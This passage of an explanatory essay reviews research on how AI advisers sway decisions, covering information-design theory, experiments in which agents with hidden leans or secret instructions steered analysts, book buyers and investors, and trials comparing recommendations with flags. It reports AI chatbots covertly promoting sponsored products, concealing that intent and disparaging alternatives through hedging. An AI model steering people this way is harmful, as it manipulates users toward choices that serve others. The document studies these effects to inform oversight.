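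P(flagged) = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6, and P(guilty | flagged) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5.

No honestly reported investigation can make this judge convict with probability greater than 0.6. Evidence can raise or lower her belief, but her average belief over all possible results must equal the 0.3 she started with. She convicts only when her belief is at least 0.5, so if she convicts with probability *q*, then 0.5*q* can't be more than 0.3, and *q* can't be more than 0.6.

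The test doesn't help the judge decide correctly more often. With it, she is right in 70 cases out of 100, convicting the 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would also be right in 70 if she ignored the prosecutor and acquitted everybody. She is never deceived, and convicting a flagged defendant is as good as any other choice she has, but the prosecutor has designed the test so that its information benefits only him.

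The size of the effect depends on the judge's standard of proof. By the same argument, the maximum conviction rate is the prior divided by the threshold, here 0.3 / 0.5, or 60%. If the judge required 90% certainty, the maximum would be 0.3 / 0.9, or about 33%, barely above the 30% from a perfect investigation. The effect also requires a decision threshold. If the judge set a fine in proportion to her belief in guilt, no choice of investigation could raise the average fine, because her beliefs would still average 0.3.

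In a memo like the one on screening, the choice of analysis can steer a decision as much as the choice of words. In the mammography fact box, deaths from breast cancer fell but deaths from all cancers didn't. An adviser that could guess this in advance could analyse only breast cancer deaths and report the result in full, as a count per 1,000, without breaking any rule about wording. AI agents already choose analyses in ways that suit a belief they have been assigned, and unlike the prosecutor, they can run many analyses and report only one.

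That difference matters for disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the outcomes would be the same if the prosecutor could hide results, as long as the judge saw which investigation he had chosen and could verify anything he said, because the judge would treat silence as bad news, as in unravelling. *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) describes a related result that disclosure requirements never change the possible outcomes when the receiver can see what evidence the sender set out to acquire. When the research is private, the receiver has to guess how selective the report is. The paper also describes a model in which the sender may do extra research to offset the receiver's suspicion.

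Medicine deals with private research partly by having researchers disclose their trials in advance. As Kamenica and Gentzkow note, major biomedical journals consider a randomised trial only if the researchers registered it before enrolling anyone. Registration shows readers which test the researchers chose, but it doesn't ensure that they chose a good one. The prosecutor's investigation would meet the registration requirement.

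### What the models leave out

In all of these models, a true sentence has the same effect however the adviser words it. Real AI systems seem to change their wording more readily than which facts they include. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations three favourable and three adverse facts in each of 160 scenarios. The models summarised the facts once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as raising enrolment. The goal hardly affected which facts they included. The largest shift in any model was a net loss of about one adverse fact in every eleven summaries. But with a goal, all 12 put favourable facts earlier and used more favourable language, such as "just $8,900" for a maximum cost of $8,900.

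A rule to report all the facts would therefore have caught very little in that experiment. But six facts fit easily into a summary, so the models had little need to drop any. An adviser with sixty studies and one page has to leave most of them out. Giannouris and colleagues also measured only the text, not its effect on readers.

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds wording to models like the prosecutor's. Framing shifts the receiver's belief before any evidence arrives, and the receiver then updates correctly on the evidence. If the prosecutor's opening words raised the judge's starting belief in guilt from 0.30 to 0.35, he could design a test that flagged more innocent defendants, and the highest possible conviction rate would rise from 60% to about 68%.

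They also prove that, when the evidence is fixed, a tiny shift in the starting belief can cause a jump in the sender's gain. In the prosecutor example, the judge's belief that a flagged defendant is guilty is exactly 0.5, so wording that made her very slightly more doubtful would turn all 60 convictions into acquittals. Wording may matter most when selection has already brought the reader to the edge of a decision.

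Wording can also change choices without changing beliefs. People in the disease problem knew all the probabilities, and the description still affected what they chose. In a preference-sensitive decision, emphasis may change how much the official minds a false alarm. These models leave out that effect because they assume that receivers already know what they want.

A helpful adviser also leaves things out, because people have limited attention, and this complicates the sceptic's reasoning. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria, 2026) models a shopping assistant whose only goal is the best outcome for the user. The assistant still limits the number of products it shows, because comparing them takes effort. A short list is therefore weak evidence of bias, and a reader who assumed the worst about every omission would reject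 good summaries along with slanted ones.

The theory also usually assumes that the adviser has a fixed goal that the reader knows. Dziuda's *Strategic Argumentation* relaxes this assumption with an adviser who can't lie but may be either honest or pursuing an agenda, like a doctor who might earn more from one treatment. In the ten-findings example, if the reader thinks the adviser is equally likely to have taken three findings at random or picked three that favour A, the reader should put A at only about 57%. That is much closer to the sceptic's 54% than to the trusting reader's 77%, because a one-sided memo is itself a sign of selection. Even if A is better, a random draw produces three findings for A only 22% of the time, while an adviser that picks its findings can almost always produce three.

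The reader may not know which way an AI system leans, since an operator's instructions can change that from one deployment to the next. AI models also don't necessarily pursue a goal in the way the theory predicts. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had eight models play a game in which they could make false statements. The model saw a number between 0 and 1 and sent a message to a receiver who wanted to guess it. The payoff rule rewarded the model for a guess that was too high by a set amount. When that amount is 0.12, a strategic sender in the most informative equilibrium says only whether the number is above or below 0.26, which is true but vague.

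The models mostly reported the true number plus their bias, such as 0.62 for a true 0.50. A receiver who knew the bias could subtract it to recover the true number, but anyone else would be wrong by the full amount. Lack of ability only partly explains this, because the reasoning models gave a correct interval in 20% to 99% of their messages when Hasani Balyani and colleagues told them how many intervals the theory prescribes. Changing the prompt can therefore make the same system strategically vague instead of transparent, and the person reading its messages may never see the prompt.

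## How far do people follow an AI that favours one option?

People often follow an AI that favours one option, even when they could reasonably have chosen another. Three randomised experiments from 2026 tested this by giving AI systems a preference. Professional analysts sided with the AI in 86% of their decisions. Book buyers picked sponsored titles nearly three times as often when a chatbot promoted them as when a search engine merely listed them first. Investors were much more likely to revise a ranking of stocks when the AI tied its argument to their lives. The AI systems rarely relied on false statements, and participants in the stock experiment could see all the evidence.

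### Analysts and a coin flip

Experts who hand work to an AI agent usually assume that they still make the decisions that matter, according to *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing caused another.

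Each participant spent about an hour analysing data for a fictional farming cooperative with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service that farms could join voluntarily. Participants had to estimate how much the service raised productivity and then recommend extending it to every farm or ending it. The board wanted a gain of about 3% to 4%. As Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists them, four choices came up along the way:

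- whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost
- whether to compare how farms changed over time or to compare their levels after adjusting for other differences
- whether to assess the whole membership or only the farms that had enrolled
- whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more

*Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the study, describes a series of choices between two defensible options, and a final recommendation. For each choice and for the recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, not to alter the data, and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

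On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were therefore about 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative (86 minus 14).

The 86% figure probably includes many people who had no opinion yet and accepted the first sensible proposal. In 77% of the decisions, the agent stated its preference before the participant had taken a position, and in 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. But the agent also changed the minds of some people who did have an opinion. When it disagreed with a position that a participant had already taken, the participant switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

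The lean had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. It raised the chance of a matching recommendation by 17 percentage points, but this was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (*p* = 0.069). With one recommendation from each of 50 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect of that size, so the result is weak evidence that the lean had no effect. The agent may also have influenced the recommendation indirectly. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four earlier choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, while always guessing the more common one would have been right 61% of the time. Exploratory results deserve less confidence than planned ones, but an indirect influence is plausible because decisions about how to define productivity, and on which farms to measure it, affect the estimate that the board will read.

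Afterwards, 52% of participants rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, but they may not have known where their reasons came from. Or they may have thought the source irrelevant, since they were asked only to justify their choices. Herdagdelen and colleagues also leave open whether participants were convinced or simply went along.

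According to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious errors in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it. These gains make deference look fairly sensible, but they don't justify favouring yield per hectare, because the agent could have prevented the coding errors without doing so.

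The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, so the registration is a weaker safeguard. That matters little for an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason to be careful with the borderline result for the recommendation. The study also used only one task, with synthetic data, and the participants knew the methods but not farming. Nearly a third had two years of analytical experience or less. Greater experience, education or self-rated expertise didn't reliably reduce the agent's influence, but a sample of 50 is too small to rule out a modest benefit.

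The main limitation is probably that the agent was instructed to take a side. An ordinary agent might present more of both sides, or change its preference between runs. But in a separate check, an agent without an assigned lean picked the same five options in 91% of its runs. If many offices used that agent, they could show the false agreement that AlgorithmWatch warns about.

### Selling a book

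The analysts' task and client were fictional, but Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested a choice that participants expected to have a small real consequence. They asked 2,012 regular eBook readers in the US to choose one book to receive from a catalogue of 5,495. The software secretly designated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so a participant who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

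Some participants used a search engine that put sponsored books at the top of each page. The others used a chatbot running one of five leading models. One version of the chatbot described all the books neutrally and showed the sponsored ones first. Another had instructions to persuade people to choose the sponsored books. Two more versions had the same instructions, with disclosure added in one and concealment in the other.

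| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasive chatbot with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Persuasive chatbot with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score is an average across participants. Each participant's score is the share of the books they identified as promoted that were sponsored, or zero if they noticed no promotion.

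The chat format had little effect by itself, since the difference between the search engine and the neutral chatbot could easily be due to chance. This also suggests that order matters little when the descriptions stay neutral. The instruction to persuade added another 34 points. All five models produced similar results, so the effect isn't specific to one company's product.

The "Sponsored" labels did little, even with an advance warning that the chatbot would promote some products. The share of participants who chose a sponsored book fell from 61.2% to 55.5%, which was not statistically significant. Going by the standard errors, the true effect of the labels could lie anywhere from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. Even a fall of 12 points would leave the chatbot far more influential than placement alone. Salvi and colleagues ran the labelled condition about two weeks after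 the unlabelled one, so this comparison is slightly less reliable than the others.

The researchers suspect that participants noticed the label but didn't connect it to the chatbot's reasons. The label shows that somebody paid to promote the book, but not that the chatbot's doubts about the other books are part of the promotion. The models occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. A simpler explanation is that some people saw the label and didn't mind, which is reasonable if the book sounds good.

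Participants' choices after the experiment give some support to the first explanation. They could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and they could reconsider once the researchers had explained the promotion. The share keeping the book then fell by about 5 percentage points in each persuasive condition, including the one with labels. The researchers seem to have told participants something that the labels had not.

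The chatbot was less persuasive when it concealed its promotion of sponsored books, but it still led 40.7% of participants to choose one. Only 14.6% reported noticing any bias.

#### What the chatbot did with its words

Salvi and colleagues then sorted the chatbots' language into eleven techniques and measured how much more often each appeared in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. In the main persuasive condition, the most common technique was the use of superlatives and emotional language, which appeared 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books. Links to the reader's tastes or circumstances appeared 65 points more often. Outright fabrication was rare, appearing 3 points more often.

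However, the techniques that best predicted a sponsored choice were applied to the books without a sponsor. In *active hedging*, the chatbot attached caveats and warnings to those books. In *understated description*, it gave them only a flat, brief mention. Fully one-sided use of hedging was associated with a sponsored choice about 21 points more often, compared with about 19 points for understated description and 12 for personalised appeals. Enthusiasm did not predict sponsored choices, probably because the persuasive chatbots used it almost every time, leaving too little variation to study.

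The experimenters randomly assigned the instruction to persuade, so that instruction did change people's choices. But the model chose its own techniques, such as hedging, as the conversation went on, so the links between those techniques and people's choices are only associations. Something about the participant could have affected both the model's wording and the final choice. For example, undecided readers might ask for more comparisons, giving the chatbot more chances to disparage rival books, and those readers might be easier to persuade anyway. Hedging would then predict success without having caused all of it. An experiment to test this would have to give similar readers the same descriptions with and without the caveats.

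The pattern is still plausible, and a rule against exaggeration would miss it. An AI memo that favours screening could describe the benefits of screening soberly but steer the official by raising doubts about every alternative. Each doubt might be justified, and only someone who compared the descriptions would notice the imbalance, so measures of this kind may also be useful in audits.

### The same stocks, explained to a particular person

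In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) isolated a subtler part of framing by changing only how the AI connected the same evidence and recommendation to the person's life.

Their 240 participants, all with some experience of investing, ranked three anonymous pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. Each company came with real market data, an argument for investing and an argument against. Participants' first rankings covered all six possible orders, so there was no obvious favourite. They then discussed the companies with an AI that argued for one of the six rankings. The researchers planned the rotation of these rankings in advance, regardless of participants' preferences. After at least five messages, participants could rank the companies again.

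For half of the participants, the AI framed its argument using details such as age, occupation, income, household and values. It might tell someone who valued stability that they would "rather own something that lasts than chase a quick flip". Separately, it matched its tone to the participant's personality for half of the participants. Every version went through the same six stages of argument and could use only facts from the company profiles. A second model, which was not told which condition each transcript came from, reviewed the transcripts and found that the versions covered the evidence about equally.

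Tailoring the argument raised the share of people who changed their ranking from 35.0% to 59.2%. It also moved rankings closer to the one the AI argued for. Matching the tone had a less certain effect. With it, 53.3% of people changed their ranking, compared with 40.8% without it, but that difference was no longer significant after Rahman and colleagues corrected for the number of outcomes they tested.

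The experiment had no group that reconsidered without an AI, and some people would have changed their minds anyway. But reconsidering alone wouldn't move them towards the AI's ranking, which was picked by rotation. When the argument wasn't tailored, people's rankings moved by an average of 1.02 on the researchers' distance scale, with a net movement of 0.98 towards the AI's ranking. With tailoring, the figures were 1.72 and 1.48. Nearly all of the change was towards the AI's ranking, though tailoring also seems to have produced some changes in other directions.

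How likely people said they were to invest in each company moved towards the AI's preferences by about 27 points, with or without tailoring. The personal details changed the order of the list, but there is no sign that they would have changed how much anyone invested.

This AI was a fairly considerate adviser by most standards. It acknowledged strengths in the stocks it ranked lower, reminded participants that the decision was theirs, and never asked them to change their ranking. The arguments for and against every company stayed on the screen. A content constraint requiring all of this would still have allowed everything that happened.

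### What people notice

In the stock experiment, participants who got the tailored argument rated the AI's influence on them at 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for the others. They still moved towards the AI's ranking despite feeling this influence, and they didn't rate the AI as detectably more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable. People whose first ranking was furthest from the AI's moved the most, partly because they had the most room to move, yet they judged its advice less correct than others did.

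Only 22.3% of book buyers who used the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. Those who did were good at identifying what it had promoted, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. This suggests that the difficulty is in becoming suspicious in the first place.

User ratings are a poor way to detect an AI adviser that steers people toward a worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 participants discussed everyday financial or emotional decisions with an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden aim to promote a worse option, such as a subscription that would lock the user in. In the financial scenarios, 87% of participants called an adviser with this aim helpful, and 79% did so when it also had a set of established influence tactics, compared with 97.5%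 for a neutral adviser. A hospital or ministry might notice this gap in a satisfaction survey if it had a neutral version to compare, but if it saw only the 87%, it would probably see no problem.

Giving the AI a hidden aim multiplied the odds that participants preferred a worse option by roughly five to eight. Preferences shifted by up to 38 points in the financial scenarios and 20 in the emotional ones. The extra tactics didn't reliably add to the effect, which fits Google DeepMind's finding that more manipulative cues aren't consistently associated with larger changes in people's beliefs. A few participants noticed the steering and mentioned possible ulterior motives without prompting.

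People may resist so little partly because they don't bother to argue with a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is better for exercise. An AI wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people said that an AI had no real opinions or that its position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. People discover some of their own objections by arguing back, so an analyst who doesn't argue may never think of the case for the other option.

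Whether expertise helps depends on whether there is an error to notice. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 20 professionals who attempted the same data-science hiring assessment with the same AI agent. Those who delegated more got further but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. The experts more often slowed down, broke the task into parts and checked the output. The study is small, but the result makes sense because an expert can recognise an invalid solution. In the farming task, both options were valid, so checking for errors would have found nothing wrong with either.

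Anyone who reviews the work later has the same problem. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* points out that a reviewer can usually judge whether an analysis is valid given its choices, but often can't tell whether the analyst made those choices because they supported a preferred conclusion. Skill doesn't always help, even when there is an error to find. An article in The Transmitter mentions a study of 50 professional mammogram readers in which the six most skilled became worse at detecting difficult cancers when they used an automated aid.

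### Persuasion and slant more generally

None of the three main experiments compared the AI with a human adviser who favoured the same option, so they don't show that AI is unusually persuasive. Broader evidence suggests that it often isn't. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel's *A Meta-analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between AI and human persuaders (a standardised gap of 0.02). But results varied a lot between studies, and the models tested are now old.

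The studies that Rahman and colleagues review also show mixed results for tailoring. Political messages written for a reader's demographic and political profile did no better than untargeted ones, and large studies of AI conversations found that prompting, further training and relevant facts mattered more than tailoring. The stock experiment may have found a larger effect because income and age bear directly on how somebody should invest, but less on whether a political argument is right. Persuasion can also correct mistakes. In one study they cite, personalised conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 20%, and the effect lasted two months.

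An AI summary can also tilt a reader's view even when it isn't meant to persuade. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 AI summaries with the original scientific texts. Most of the ten models stated broader conclusions than the originals, even when prompted for accuracy. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in summaries by human experts. A summary can easily turn a result about the patients in one trial into a general claim about what a treatment does. An official who relied on such summaries might see stronger support for every programme, which would favour action over inaction without favouring any particular supplier.

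Giving the model a goal adds a more deliberate slant, as in the JANUS experiment. Both that experiment and Peters and Chin-Yee's examined only the text, not what readers then decided. The concern about slanted summaries therefore combines two separate findings, that models change the slant and that slanted presentation can change choices.

### When is a preference just good advice?

A good doctor or accountant also favours one option, and clients who follow them aren't making a mistake. High agreement with an AI would be welcome if its recommendations were usually better than people's own choices. A recommendation reflects expertise rather than bias if it depends on the facts of the case and the aims of the person deciding.

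Suppose that A and B are equally likely to be the better option for a client. An expert recommends A in 90% of the cases where A is better and in 30% of the cases where B is better. A recommendation of A therefore triples the odds that A is better (0.9 / 0.3 = 3), which raises the probability from 50% to 75%. An adviser who flips a coin recommends A half the time whichever option is better. The ratio is then 1, so the recommendation should not change the client's estimate of 50%.

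Herdagdelen and colleagues' agent was the second kind of adviser. Its arguments contained real information, for example about yield per hectare, but a coin flip decided which option it recommended, so the choice of option carried no information. Participants still treated the recommendation as a good guide. They had little chance of detecting the problem from one conversation, because the agent made a competent, honest case for whichever option the coin flip selected.

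If the cooperative were short of land, yield per hectare would probably make more sense as a measure, and if it were short of cash, yield per unit of cost would. An expert adviser would find out which was scarce, or explain that the choice depended on it. Tailoring can also reflect expertise, because an investor's age and income matter and a financial adviser ought to ask about them. In the stock experiment, though, the AI used those details only to justify whichever ranking it had been assigned.

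Real systems are harder to classify than experimental ones. The agent that picked the same five options in 91% of its runs might have been following good statistical practice, or a habit from training that had little justification. Its consistency fits both explanations. Changing the cooperative's circumstances and checking whether the recommendation changed too would be more informative.

### From the laboratory to real stakes

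The direction of these effects probably carries over to real decisions better than their size does. Published nudge experiments found average effects about six times as large as those in government field trials, and some of the same reasons for caution apply here. Participants had one session, a self-contained task and little to lose. The choices in Sabour and colleagues' study were entirely hypothetical. The book experiment came closest to a real purchase, but roughly two thirds of its participants would rather have had a dollar than the book they had just picked, whether or not the chatbot had persuaded them.

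Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, describes the farming study's task as relatively low-stakes and fairly value-neutral. Lasser hypothesizes that people are easier to influence when a task matters less to them and when the AI's bias agrees with their own. This seems likely, but none of the three main experiments varied the stakes, so they can't show how quickly the effect would shrink as the stakes rise.

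The effect might also not shrink much outside experiments. People don't always slow down when real money is at stake. In a NerdWallet survey that Rahman and colleagues cite, one in five Americans who had followed AI financial advice acted on it immediately, without a follow-up question. Salvi and colleagues promoted books at random, whereas an actual advertiser would match products to customers. Somebody who uses the same assistant every day might come to trust it more, or might learn its habits and grow sceptical, but single-session experiments can't show which.

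People also care more about some parts of a decision than others. An official with a firm view on cancer screening may well resist a memo's final recommendation, and colleagues may object to it too. The same official is less likely to have a view on whether the analysis should count deaths from one cancer or deaths from all causes, and the AI may have made that choice before anyone considered it.

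## Should an AI say what to do or only describe the situation?

The simplest framing constraint would let an AI report facts, flags and risks but never name an action. This has some support from a trial with clinicians and laypeople, in which a biased model changed people's decisions when it recommended an action but had no detectable effect when it only raised a flag. But flags also weakened an unbiased model's influence, and in a later trial physicians did best when the AI named a single treatment. Describing instead of recommending seems mainly to make advice less influential, which helps only if the advice is worse than people's own judgment.

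### Police or medical help

In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to send either medical help or the police. They were told to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers assigned the man's race and religion at random, so the man in the same call could be white for one participant and African-American for another.

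About a fifth of participants decided without AI. The rest saw advice from a language model, which for some was much more likely to suggest the police if the man was African-American or Muslim, and for others treated all groups alike. Prescriptive advice took the form "our model thinks you should call for police help". Participants given descriptive advice saw only a message that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence, and they saw no flag when the model favoured medical help.

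The results are odds ratios. If half of participants would call the police for a white man, an odds ratio of 1.5 means that 60% would do so for an African-American man in the same situation.

| Odds ratio for calling the police | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American or white man | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Clinicians: Muslim man or religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
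| Non-experts: African-American or white man | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim man or religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the odds ratios for biased instructions differed significantly from 1, but that alone doesn't prove that instructions and flags had different effects. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals suggests that their effects differed for religion, but the difference for race could be due to chance.

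The evidence on how often people followed the model is stronger. When the biased model told clinicians to call the police, their odds of doing so were 2.82 times as high as when it didn't. When it raised a flag, the odds ratio was 0.87, which is statistically indistinguishable from no influence. For non-experts, the ratios were 3.82 and 0.99.

The unbiased model also lost influence. For clinicians, its ratio fell from 2.74 with instructions to 1.57 with flags. For non-experts, it fell from 2.87 to 1.18 and was no longer significant. Adam and colleagues measured whether race and religion affected decisions, not whether the decisions were right for the caller, so the experiment can't show what people lose by paying less attention to a good model. Someone who ignored the AI would have done well by their measure, because participants without AI showed no detectable bias.

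### One treatment or several

Doctors treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, asked 228 US critical care physicians to choose a treatment plan for the next four hours in up to six difficult cases. Each case had 14 to 16 possible plans. Five specialists had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had their highest rating for that case.

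Each physician got one type of advice, and decided one randomly chosen case without any.

| Advice | Optimal choices | Expected if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI | 47.1% | |

The only significant difference was between the recommended treatment and the options to avoid (odds ratio 2.08, *p* = 0.002). In the preregistered analysis, which used the specialists' full seven-point ratings, that difference was barely significant (*p* = 0.049). No format was significantly better or worse than no AI, though the recommended treatment came fairly close to being significantly better (*p* = 0.077). So the trial gives some evidence that naming one treatment works better than naming treatments to avoid, but doesn't establish that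 any of the advice helped.

The AI gave weak advice in these cases, which the researchers had chosen for their difficulty. In an earlier test on the records of 6,928 patients, its recommendations had looked better overall than what the patients' own doctors did, but not in some kinds of complex case. If physicians had simply moved towards its advice, their decisions should have become worse.

Sivaraman and colleagues think that physicians avoided this by adapting the advice. The plans form a grid of fluids against vasopressors, and an adjacent plan differs from the AI's by one step in one of the two. For example, if the AI recommended stopping both, a physician might stop the fluids but keep one vasopressor. When the recommendation was poor, physicians chose an adjacent plan 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% without AI (*p* = 0.09). When it was good, the share fell from 48.7% without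 AI to 21.3% with it. Under poor advice, adjacent plans were optimal far more often than plans further away.

Seven physicians wrote that the AI had made them consider the case more carefully, and five of those had seen the single recommendation. One felt as if "someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

This explanation is less certain than the main result because the researchers added the analysis after collecting the data. With only six cases, the AI's poor plans may also have been close to good ones by chance. If so, a physician who moved halfway towards the AI's plan would have reached a good plan without judging the advice. The physicians also were not consistently selective. The share choosing exactly what the AI recommended rose from 8.0% to 26.8%, and the rise was not detectably smaller when the recommendation was poor.

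The less prescriptive formats could mislead people too. When the AI wrongly told physicians to avoid a good treatment, the share who chose it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

### Why the results differ

The sepsis trial is not evidence against flags, because no physician in it saw one. A flag names no action, but all three sepsis formats named actions, even if only actions to avoid. The sepsis recommendation was also milder than the crisis-line one. It offered a plan "you may want to consider", while the crisis-line recommendation used the word "should".

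The sepsis task also left more room for adapting advice, whereas somebody choosing between police and medical help can only follow a recommendation or reject it. Errors may also have been easier to notice in the sepsis task. A poor treatment plan may look wrong for the patient in the case notes, but a suggestion to send the police may look reasonable for each caller, with the bias visible only across many calls. This could explain why expertise seemed to help in one trial but not the other. Most of the sepsis physicians (78%) rated themselves experts in treating sepsis. The crisis-line clinicians were making a decision that wasn't strictly medical, and biased instructions affected them about as much as they affected laypeople.

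Mental load is another possible explanation. Some physicians who saw several options complained that the options conflicted, and 23 of those who saw options to avoid said they would rather know what to do. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a single recommendation left more attention for the patient. That is plausible, but the evidence is mostly comments from a small share of participants.

How success is measured probably matters most. In the crisis-line trial, any format that made people ignore the biased model would have looked successful. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that the way advice was presented changed how often people followed an AI, but not how well they distinguished correct from incorrect advice. The AI was right 75% of the time, and overruling it was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. In that experiment, a format that led people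 to follow the AI less often would have protected them from a bad model but made them worse off with a good one.

A smaller study, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), had 35 clinicians decide under time pressure whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. One AI display summarised the patient's information as it arrived, and another did the same but added a recommendation at the end. Compared with no AI, the odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with the recommendation and 1.26 times as high with the summary alone. Only the improvement with the recommendation was statistically significant, and the two displays didn't differ significantly from each other.

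It isn't clear that the recommendation caused the improvement. Many clinicians settled on a final answer while information was still arriving. Those early answers were right 64% of the time with the display that would later add a recommendation and 55% of the time with the other display, although the two had looked the same up to that point. Clinicians saw a correct recommendation in 203 decisions and changed a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of them.

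### Evidence instead of an answer

An AI can also describe a situation more fully than a flag does. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, imagines two friends with good judgment. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise. When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster.

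Miller calls the Prudence approach *evaluative AI*. In his example, a doctor examines a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The AI highlights the three most likely without choosing among them. If the doctor selects one, the AI lists the features that support that diagnosis, such as scarring and location, and those that count against it, such as an asymmetric shape. The doctor decides which diagnoses to explore and when to stop.

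Miller bases his argument partly on how good decision-makers work. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on one diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind did not do much better. The best trainees quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it. A system that recommends an answer and defends it gives little help with that search. Miller limits his proposal to decisions with fairly high stakes, made by people who are accountable and have time. He acknowledges that his approach will probably take more effort, and that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too.

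#### What the tests found

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the idea with 302 laypeople who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The AI calculated a *weight of evidence* for each feature of a house:

weight = log [ P(feature if the price band is right) / P(feature if it is wrong) ].

A positive weight supports the price band and a negative one counts against it. The ratio in brackets works like the one in the ten-findings example.

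Participants who saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it agreed with the AI in 74% of the cases where it was wrong. That fell to 53% among participants who saw the evidence for and against each of the three price bands but no answer. This second group also disagreed with the AI slightly more often when it was right (24% of the time, compared with 18%), but their probability estimates were somewhat more accurate overall, and they took no longer.

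However, the researchers chose the 12 houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them. With a better model, the same caution could cause more errors than it prevents. Suppose a model is wrong in a share *w* of cases and people's rates of agreement stay the same. The evaluative format then prevents at most 20.6*w* errors per 100 decisions and causes 6.6(1 − *w*), so it reduces errors overall only if *w* is above about 0.24. The true threshold is probably higher, because someone who rejects a wrong price band can still choose another wrong one.

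*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no benefit from evaluative AI. In this preregistered experiment, 375 people in Germany estimated how likely four individuals were to earn more than the median income. The evaluative AI group had the worst average score of the five groups, and people who saw only a recommendation had the best, but the differences were not significant. The evaluative group also took about ten seconds longer per estimate than the recommendation group.

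Participants in this experiment had to click to see the evidence, whereas Le and colleagues displayed it automatically. Only 63% opened the evidence on both sides in every round, so the tool may have failed partly because people didn't use it. The AI also wasn't much better than the participants, which limited how much any format could help. Both experiments used laypeople making unfamiliar judgments, so neither tested Miller's proposal on the accountable experts it was meant for.

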